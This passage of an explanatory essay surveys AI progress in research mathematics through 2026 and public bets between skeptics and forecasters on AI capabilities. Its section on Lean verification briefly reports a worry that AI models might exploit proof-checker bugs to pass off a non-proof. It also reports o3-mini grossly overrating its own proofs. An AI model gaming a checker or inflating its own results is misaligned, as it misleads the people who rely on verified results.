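| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 24.5% | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.7% | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19.0% | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 4.8% | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.6% | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 2.9% | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 2.9% | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2.1% | 19.5 |

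None of the first six models reached 5 percent. Four later models did, but solutions were already online by then, and they earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on problem 5. Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models also called essential steps trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always continue. QwQ correctly worked out that the answer to problem 5 was all the even numbers, but submitted only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attributed this mistake to training that rewards a single final answer in a box.

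On April 5, 2025, Davis and Marcus wrote in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that a low score on such hard problems was no disgrace. They objected that the models had never recognized a failure, and had confidently presented a broken proof each time. In their view, the important challenge was getting a model to say "I give up". They contrasted the models with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. A separate program checks each proof, so AlphaProof can't present a wrong proof as correct, though it may fail to find one that works.

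The scores from o3-mini strongly support them, since it gave its own proofs more than 20 times as many points as human graders did, even when it was given a correct solution. But "never" soon proved slightly too strong, because when Petrov and colleagues tested o3, it wrote in two attempts at problem 2 that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

### Gold medals in July

At the IMO that July, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an unnamed OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth, which only 6 of the 630 contestants solved completely. Twenty-six contestants scored higher than the models. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and the IMO president confirmed DeepMind's score in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI hired its own judges.

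A year earlier, AlphaProof and a companion system had earned a silver-level score, but people had to translate the problems for them, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, Deep Think needed no translation and finished within the time limit. It wrote its proofs in English, like the models that had done badly in March.

The change of contest explains little of the improvement, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best publicly available model tested on the same IMO problems, averaged only 13 points. Better prompting may explain more. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems with a multi-step procedure, though they included hints for two of them. In April, Davis and Marcus had said that anyone who thought better prompts would help had the burden of proving it. They reported this partial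 proof themselves in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

Davis and Marcus called the medals "awfully impressive" but saw little reason to assume that the models' undisclosed methods would work on other kinds of problems. They also asked whether the models had given up on problem 6 or written nonsense, since a score of zero could mean either. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recently predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which Davis and Marcus called "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

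Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was also cautious. In a post that Willison reproduced, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He wrote that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. But he said the obstacles he listed, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, might soon disappear.

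### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

Litt had already bet on his view. In March 2025 he wrote that by 2030 AI would probably be involved in a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, but that it was "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own". Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, disagreed and offered a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt agreed to pay three times as much if he lost. At those odds, Litt would break even if AI had a 25 percent chance of succeeding, so he must have thought the chance was lower.

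*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) lists the terms. The papers had to be in number theory and as good as those published in the *Annals* in 2025. The AI could have no detailed mathematical guidance and could use up to $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt himself would judge the papers in March 2030.

By February 2026 Litt had written, "I now expect to lose this bet," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had solved ten open problems. No AI had yet met the bet's terms, so the concession is a well-qualified skeptic's revised forecast rather than a passed test. He told Be Giant that he was conceding because he expected an AI to meet the terms very soon.

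Litt also said he had been wrong to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, since the models' best work covered only a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He still thought the models lacked many human skills, but that they could manage without those skills because they far exceeded people in other respects, such as how much they knew.

### New theorems in 2026

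AI companies rarely include failures in their announcements. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof as a fairer test, using ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own unpublished papers. In the first round, early in 2026, an OpenAI model proved five and Google's Aletheia about six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model in the second round, in June, got six or seven of ten new problems basically right. These results suggest that by mid-2026 the models could do real research mathematics but were still unreliable.

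An internal OpenAI model solved the first famous problem on May 20. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3-by-3 grid have 12 such pairs, and mathematicians believed that carefully scaled square grids were essentially the best arrangement for large n. The model, which OpenAI described as a general-purpose reasoning model, found an infinite family of better arrangements. These have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, while the grids have fewer than any such power of n once n is large enough. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Litt calls the proof the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself.

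In September OpenAI proved that a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up" under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Blowing up means that a quantity such as the flow's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000 to anyone who determines whether this can happen. The work used about 10,000 autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. It cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

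The proof depends on an outside force acting on the fluid. As Scientific American explained, this solves the Clay problem as written, but many experts had imagined the problem without such a force, and some may call using one a loophole.

A dispute about credit also raised the possibility of contamination from users' private prompts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a rival proof. Buckmaster has published his correspondence with OpenAI from the days before the announcement. He alleges that OpenAI would not say whether it had trained the model on user data, which might have included their prompts. The alleged refusal is a reason for OpenAI to disclose more, but it isn't evidence that the model had seen their work. In November the two men announced a stronger result.

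On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the model's design or how often it had failed. He thought the system could be a step toward AGI, or just a clever use of formal checking and synthetic training data with no value outside mathematics. The missing failure rate makes it harder to judge how reliable the model is, but hundreds of successes show that such a system can prove new theorems, however many attempts failed.

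Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Many computer scientists had relied on this assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Many of these results came with code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked completely, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows. Elegant or confident wording doesn't affect the kernel, so it can't make the mistake o3-mini made as a grader.

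People can still misread what the kernel has accepted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

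Readers therefore have to ask four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid according to the kernel and other checkers?

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code cannot verify the paper's main result because it does not include a statement of that result. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960. Its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture itself.

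The kernel can also have bugs. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding these bugs that year, and that people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. As a precaution, the Lean community runs important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers. Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

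### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no value. The hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) is zero, apart from the known cases s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

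This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million. In October, an AI proof had shown that the real parts lie between 1/8 and 7/8. Before that, nobody could exclude any fixed part of the interval from 0 to 1.

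Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The proof takes its statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that experts had vetted long before. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

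Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems in 2026.

The people who had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance were mainly those worried about AI, not skeptics. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer in order to prove it. This is weak support, because the scenario illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not how capable a system must be to find the proof. After the proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the hypothesis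 "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof contradicted some of the skeptics' expectations about timing, including Litt's remark about the horizon, but they had not set it as a test.

The proof would not have won Besiroglu's bet. It is in number theory, but Alpöge guided the work and published code instead of a paper. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof would not have won either, because it is in another field and cost far more than $100,000.

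### Objections that came before the proofs

In April 2025, Davis and Marcus complained that models can't tell when a proof is wrong, and the complaint has held up fairly well. OpenAI had to retract three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. At the time of the Riemann proof, Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he knew of no Lean-certified AI result that anyone had needed to retract. Davis and Marcus were right that formal checking would solve the problem. But they credited "powerful, completely hand-written, symbolic reasoning systems" for AlphaProof's avoidance of it. In the Riemann proof, people wrote the checkers and the basic library, while Claude and Alpöge produced the 17.4 million lines of argument.

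Their "pure fantasy" prediction fared worse, because Schmidt's forecast was at most slightly early. An AI disproved Erdős's conjecture within a year of the prediction, and the Navier-Stokes proof came about three and a half months later. Schmidt may have been too optimistic about the date, since in mid-2026 the best model still failed three or four of ten First Proof problems. Whether any system is a world-class mathematician also depends on how much of Litt's "sliver" it must cover.

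In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus recalls another prediction, made in 2024, that methods based on checking answers would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. This fits the results so far. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The two men disagree about how much can be checked. Marcus named medicine, business and robotics as fields where checking is hard, while Yudkowsky thought it was possible in improving AI itself.

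### Objections that came after them

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that Claude could not have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician had guided it for months. Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, partly confirms this. Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding real problem.

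In the same statement, Alpöge credited Claude with much of what followed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and surprised him dozens of times. At one point the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a weighted count of primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline of the main advances covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found the proof without him, so given Marcus's objection, the proof can't be treated as the work of AI alone. The objection doesn't show that Claude's part was routine, though, and it applies much less to the Erdős result, which Litt described as autonomous.

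Marcus also argued that the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines contributed by hundreds or thousands of people. Other fields have nothing similar. That is a good reason to doubt that medicine will progress as fast, but it explains less about how models find proofs. Deep Think won its medal with proofs in English. The agents working on Navier-Stokes could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they had a proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. Lean may still have been used in training, which OpenAI has not described. But seven Lean experts, including Buzzard, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and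 informally".

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, used a rule of thumb of 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook and assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166 pages would take 132,800 hours of human work, compared with those 17 hours. Formalizing published proofs is one of the tasks in the bet Marcus made in 2024.

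Marcus compared the result to the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue, which Marcus said used brute force and led to little else. The comparison is a useful warning, since people did expect too much from computer chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Astra solved open problems in mathematics in August, formalized the Navier-Stokes proof in September and finished nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games the same month. These results count against the comparison, but they don't contradict Marcus's 2024 prediction, because success is easy to check in all of these tasks.

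De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can understand and share. It gives each of them a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else, because in principle they can check the proof themselves. Nobody can do this with Alpöge's code, since reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years.

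Philosophers raised similar concerns in the 1970s, when a computer helped prove the four-color theorem about maps, so De Toffoli and Duede did not invent this standard to dismiss AI. Their objection concerns what mathematicians gain from a proof. It gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and an author who can reason may still produce an unreadable proof. The objection also does not apply to the Erdős result, since mathematicians understood that proof well enough to explain it in their own paper.

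The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years, but he disagrees with the skeptics about the models. In the title of his post, he mocks the term "stochastic parrots", which comes from a 2021 paper co-written by Emily Bender and describes systems that string words together without reference to meaning. Such a system should not be able to prove a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove since 1859.

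Bender could reply that a Lean proof consists only of symbols, and that a checker can verify it without knowing what a prime number is. This reply would preserve her claim that language models don't understand meaning. But if proving the Riemann hypothesis is only symbol manipulation, then so is adding three and five, and the sum that she and Koller gave GPT-2 did not test whether it understood meaning.

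## Wagers with dates and judges

Several of the disputes so far began after a model had passed a test, when people disagreed about what the skeptic had predicted. A wager settles much of this in advance, because the two sides write down the task and the score that counts as success, set a deadline, and often name a judge. The loser pays and has to admit the mistake in public, which probably mattered more than the money to most of the people below. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote a "Bettor's Oath", quoted by the forecasting website Metaculus. Anyone who takes it promises, when challenged, to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant."

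### Odds and beliefs

It is tempting to work out how confident people are from the odds they accept. Someone who risks an amount L to win an amount W breaks even on average if the probability of winning is

p = L / (L + W)

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he would expect to profit only if he put the probability above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91 percent. Marcus would expect to profit at any lower probability, whether he thought AI had an 80 percent chance of succeeding or no chance at all. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, includes a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

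Another problem with bets about very powerful AI is that the winner may have no use for the money. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a forum post about interest rates, argues that betting on the early arrival of such AI just ties up your capital until it loses its value, because by then you are either dead or extremely rich. Caplan's solution is to pay first. Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that he gave Greg Colburn $250 in 2026, and that Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on January 1, 2030. For Colburn this is a loan at an interest rate of at least about 19 percent a year above inflation.

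### A llama with a bell on its tail

DALL-E 2, a 2022 OpenAI model that draws pictures from written descriptions, often mixed up the details. When Scott Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a scene as the description specifies. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words model", which registers the words in a description but not how they relate.

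Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. One of his readers, Vitor, replied that drawing such scenes required an internal model of the world, and that language models had the same weakness. Vitor thought a true solution was "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it.

They agreed on five scenes:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
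- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the five scenes had a picture that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

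Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, and accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the basketball was closer to orange than red, and the robot did not pass as a farmer in a cathedral. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

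| When | Model | Who judged | Scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A forum user | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, later | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 of 5 |

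Gwern agreed in June 2025 that Alexander had won, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Enthusiasts had earlier been too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90 percent chance that Chen would declare a win in 2023, but he didn't. People also judged the same pictures differently. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* accepted the fox, but Alexander thought it had no lipstick.

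The terms were generous to Alexander, because a model that usually failed could still have won him the bet. A model that gets any given picture right one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a 77 percent chance of reaching that mark on three or more of the five scenes. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model with a one-in-ten success rate would do that, on average, once in 100,000 attempts.

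A day after Alexander's announcement, Marcus responded in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He conceded that Alexander had won but disputed the announcement's implication that AI had "mastered" compositionality. The five scenes had been public for three years, and a developer could have trained a model on similar ones. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure on a longer prompt, in which the fox wears lipstick, reads a newspaper and holds a basketball while a raven with a key sits on its shoulder.

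Training on the published scenes can't explain all of GPT-4o's successes, because it also correctly drew a new scene that Marcus made up, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Its failures involved more objects or unusual bodies. That pattern fits a limited skill better than memorization, and it supports Marcus's objection to the word "mastered". But Vitor's claim that drawing such scenes was AI-complete was stronger than what Marcus needed to defend. Either that claim was wrong, or the five prompts, which Vitor had agreed to, were a bad test of it.

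Marcus also predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. He offered Alexander a new bet but didn't say how many failures someone would have to find, or how quickly.

### Caplan's midterms

Caplan had gone nearly two decades without losing a public bet when he bet against AI. According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm in January 2023, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95 percent of heavily promoted new technologies disappoint, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception.

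Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, bet Caplan $500 and paid it in advance. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Because Caplan is grading his own bet, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an unfair exam.

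About three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73, well above the 60 required for an A. That would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wondered whether his blog post about the exam had ended up in the training data, so he also gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got 74 out of 90, a higher score than any student's.

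Even so, Caplan did not concede. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right if an AI has an 88 to 90 percent chance of getting an A on each exam. At 90 percent, it would get at least five As on six exams 89 percent of the time, leaving Caplan an 11 percent chance of winning.

Some of the marks on the first exam also support the skeptics. GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what an assigned author had argued. On the other four true-or-false questions, which required it to apply economic reasoning, it got 21 points out of 40. It scored only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing mechanics would raise their wages, a basic supply and demand question. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports a score of 4 out of 90 on questions from a University of Rochester course. An A from one professor was therefore weak evidence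 that GPT-4 could reason about economics in general. Some of Caplan's readers also complained that he took off points for disagreeing with his politics, though that would have lowered GPT-4's score.

### Seven milestones

Barnett had earlier bet on the other side. In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later bet against Daniel Litt on mathematics, thought this was far too high. They argued that such powerful AI was further away, not that language models couldn't reason.

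Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

1. A score above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam
2. A single training run that uses more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware worth $1 billion
3. More than 90 percent on MATH, a set of contest problems, without a calculator
4. More than 80 percent on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test
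5. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
6. A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed
7. Tesla software that makes fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles

They would win if AI reached no more than one of these by the deadline. They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favor for 2030, and two people accepted. One agreed to risk $1,500 to win $500 on the later date, which makes sense only for someone who thinks AI has at least a 75 percent chance of reaching two or more of the milestones by then.

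A commenter objected that a person could believe everything in the original post and still turn the bet down, because 30 percent is far below 75 percent. The reply was that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30 percent chance should give the milestones a much higher chance. Others doubted that the milestones had to come first, because an AI that was extremely good at writing software might become dangerous before any robot could unload a dishwasher.

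Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Both conceded at least two years before the first deadline, so they were predicting that they would lose, as Litt was when he conceded to Besiroglu in 2026. Barnett later called the offer a bad bet even for someone who expected AGI to take decades. He pointed out that a score of 80 percent on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25 percent, would not show great competence in any subject. The Olympiad medals of July 2025 probably met the fifth milestone.

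| Wager | What AI had to do | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022 | Reach two of seven milestones by 2026 or 2030 | Up to $1,000 from them | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander and Vitor, June 2022 | Draw three of five scenes by June 2025 | $100 each | Alexander won |
| Caplan and Barnett, January 2023 | Get five As on six exams by January 2029 | $500 each | GPT-4 got an A on both exams it took in 2023, but Caplan did not concede |

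The people who expected less from AI did badly in all three bets. But the table doesn't include bets that skeptics offered and nobody accepted, and the skeptics would probably have won some of those.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and, with Ernest Davis, wrote five tasks. To count as AGI, an AI would have to do at least three:

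- watch a movie and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- do the same for a novel, going beyond what the text literally says
- cook competently in a kitchen it has never seen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking with someone who is not an expert
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

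The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters brought the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied three days later, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) complained in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and he never took the bet.

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against this too, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* later rated Musk's forecast "mostly false", so Marcus would probably have won. It added that the forecast was hard to evaluate because AI was so much better at some things than others. The open letter to Musk didn't define "smarter" or name a judge, so this offer would have been much harder to settle than the 2022 offer.

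### The wager with Brundage

The bet that Brundage accepted on December 30, 2024, uses tasks from two of Marcus's earlier lists. They left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly because progress in robot hardware is hard to predict. AI has to be able to do eight of these ten by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream movie, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
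2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with no obvious made-up facts.
4. Pick up the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write cogent and persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases.
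6. Reliably produce bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description or by working with a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, again almost alone.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, also almost alone.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify.

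If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both men have promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Losing would mainly hurt the loser's reputation.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The panel has broad discretion and may consult anyone, take months, and judge for itself how general the successful systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some adaptation to each task is allowed. The two men wanted to know what would be technically feasible with modest resources, which they put at about $1 million of computation and 10 person-weeks of work per task, so a task can count as done even if nobody has built a system for it.

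They softened the proof task after Litt raised concerns. The judges will pick 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Each proof may use only definitions and theorems that are already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to them within a limited number of extra pages. The two men have not yet set that limit. The AI must get all 20 right, so a system that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would pass only 36 percent of the time.

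Brundage's side of the bet reflects what the announcement calls his "strong confidence". He would break even if each of the ten tasks independently had about an 89 percent chance of success. He expected very rapid progress by default but was not sure this was ideal, and thought there should be "brakes". Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* were much less confident, giving him a 17 percent chance of winning in January 2025. At that probability, his side would lose $16,260 on average.

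### The ten tasks in December 2026

In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. On September 3, 2026, the day ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. That could be true even if AI had not tried all ten. The judges will also answer a slightly different question, since they will consider what a system could do with a modest budget. And Marcus wrote this before the strongest evidence on tasks 9 and 10 came out.

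For video games, the best evidence in favor is Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its own working, at a cost far below the bet's allowance. But the task covers "almost any" video game, and nothing in ARC-AGI-3's games moves until the player acts. A fast three-dimensional game also requires quick reactions and good vision, and visual mistakes were the main weakness of leading models in Google's exam of November 2026. Marcus had seen Astra's scores when he made his September statement, so he evidently didn't think they were enough.

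The proof task may be the closest to completion. Days after Marcus's statement, Astra translated the Navier-Stokes proof into Lean. That proof is much longer than a typical paper's, but it is only one success, and the bet requires 20 out of 20. A system also has to formalize each paper's main theorem, and the Lean code for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 October theorems failed to do this. OpenAI wasn't attempting Marcus's task, but a system that left out the main result at that rate would pass all 20 papers only about 6 percent of the time.

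On scientific discovery, the Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs are important enough to cast doubt on Marcus's "none". However, human mathematicians directed the work on both, and the Navier-Stokes proof cost more than the allowance. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was autonomous, but it is a smaller result. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since it has no Nobel Prize, and whether answering a famous old question shifts a paradigm.

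AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes a related point about which system deserves credit. A more capable internal model found the Navier-Stokes proof, and Astra only formalized it. Two systems sharing the work would probably be acceptable under the bet, but Brundage's case weakens as more tasks need their own special system.

The difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably matters most in writing large programs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years or even decades, where the work needs few new ideas and the results are easy to check. For 90 percent reliability, it predicted a limit closer to hours or days of human work. Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a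 computer's command line.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports a test closer to the bet's description. The writer had Claude Code rebuild the interactive web page for a complex economic model. The page worked, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The writer gave AI a 10 percent chance of doing this correctly on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by late 2027.

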